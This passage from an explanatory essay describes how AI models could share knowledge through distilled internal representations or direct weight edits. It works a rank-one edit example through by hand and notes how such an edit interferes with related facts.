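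The second route is to share internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. DeepSeek already does this in a limited way. Its models choose among more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every teacher's probability for every token would take too much space. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing the output of each teacher's last internal layer, a much shorter list, and using the teacher's final layer to recover the probabilities when training the student.

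This saves space without losing information, but only because the developers kept the part of the teacher that can decode the numbers. A different model would need its own decoder. Models with a common base start with the same internal code, although fine-tuning can change it. Models from different families would first need a trained translator, as Sotala and Valpola expected for brains connected through an exocortex.

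The third route is to edit the weights directly. Suppose one layer has weights W and receives a pattern of signals k whenever the model reads about a certain fact. The layer now outputs W · k, and an engineer wants it to output v instead. The smallest change that does this is

change in W = (v − W · k) × k / (k · k)

For example, let the weights W be (1, 1) and the input pattern k be (3, 4). The layer's output is 7, and the engineer wants 12. The change is 5 × (3, 4) / 25, or (0.6, 0.8), so the new weights are (1.6, 1.8) and the output is 4.8 + 7.2 = 12. The pattern (4, −3) is at right angles to k, so its output stays at 1. But the pattern (3, 3) is similar to k, so its output rises from 6 to 10.2.

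Such an edit can preserve a rare fact at full strength, where averaging would dilute it. If all the copies have the same weights, an engineer can apply one edit to every copy without retraining any of them. But the example shows how edits interfere with related knowledge. A layer that receives 4,096 signals has room for at most 4,096 patterns at right angles to one another, and the patterns for related facts usually overlap long before the layer reaches that limit. Someone also has to identify the fact, the pattern and the right output before making the edit, which is feasible for a new phone number but much harder for a surgeon's skill or a negotiator's judgement.
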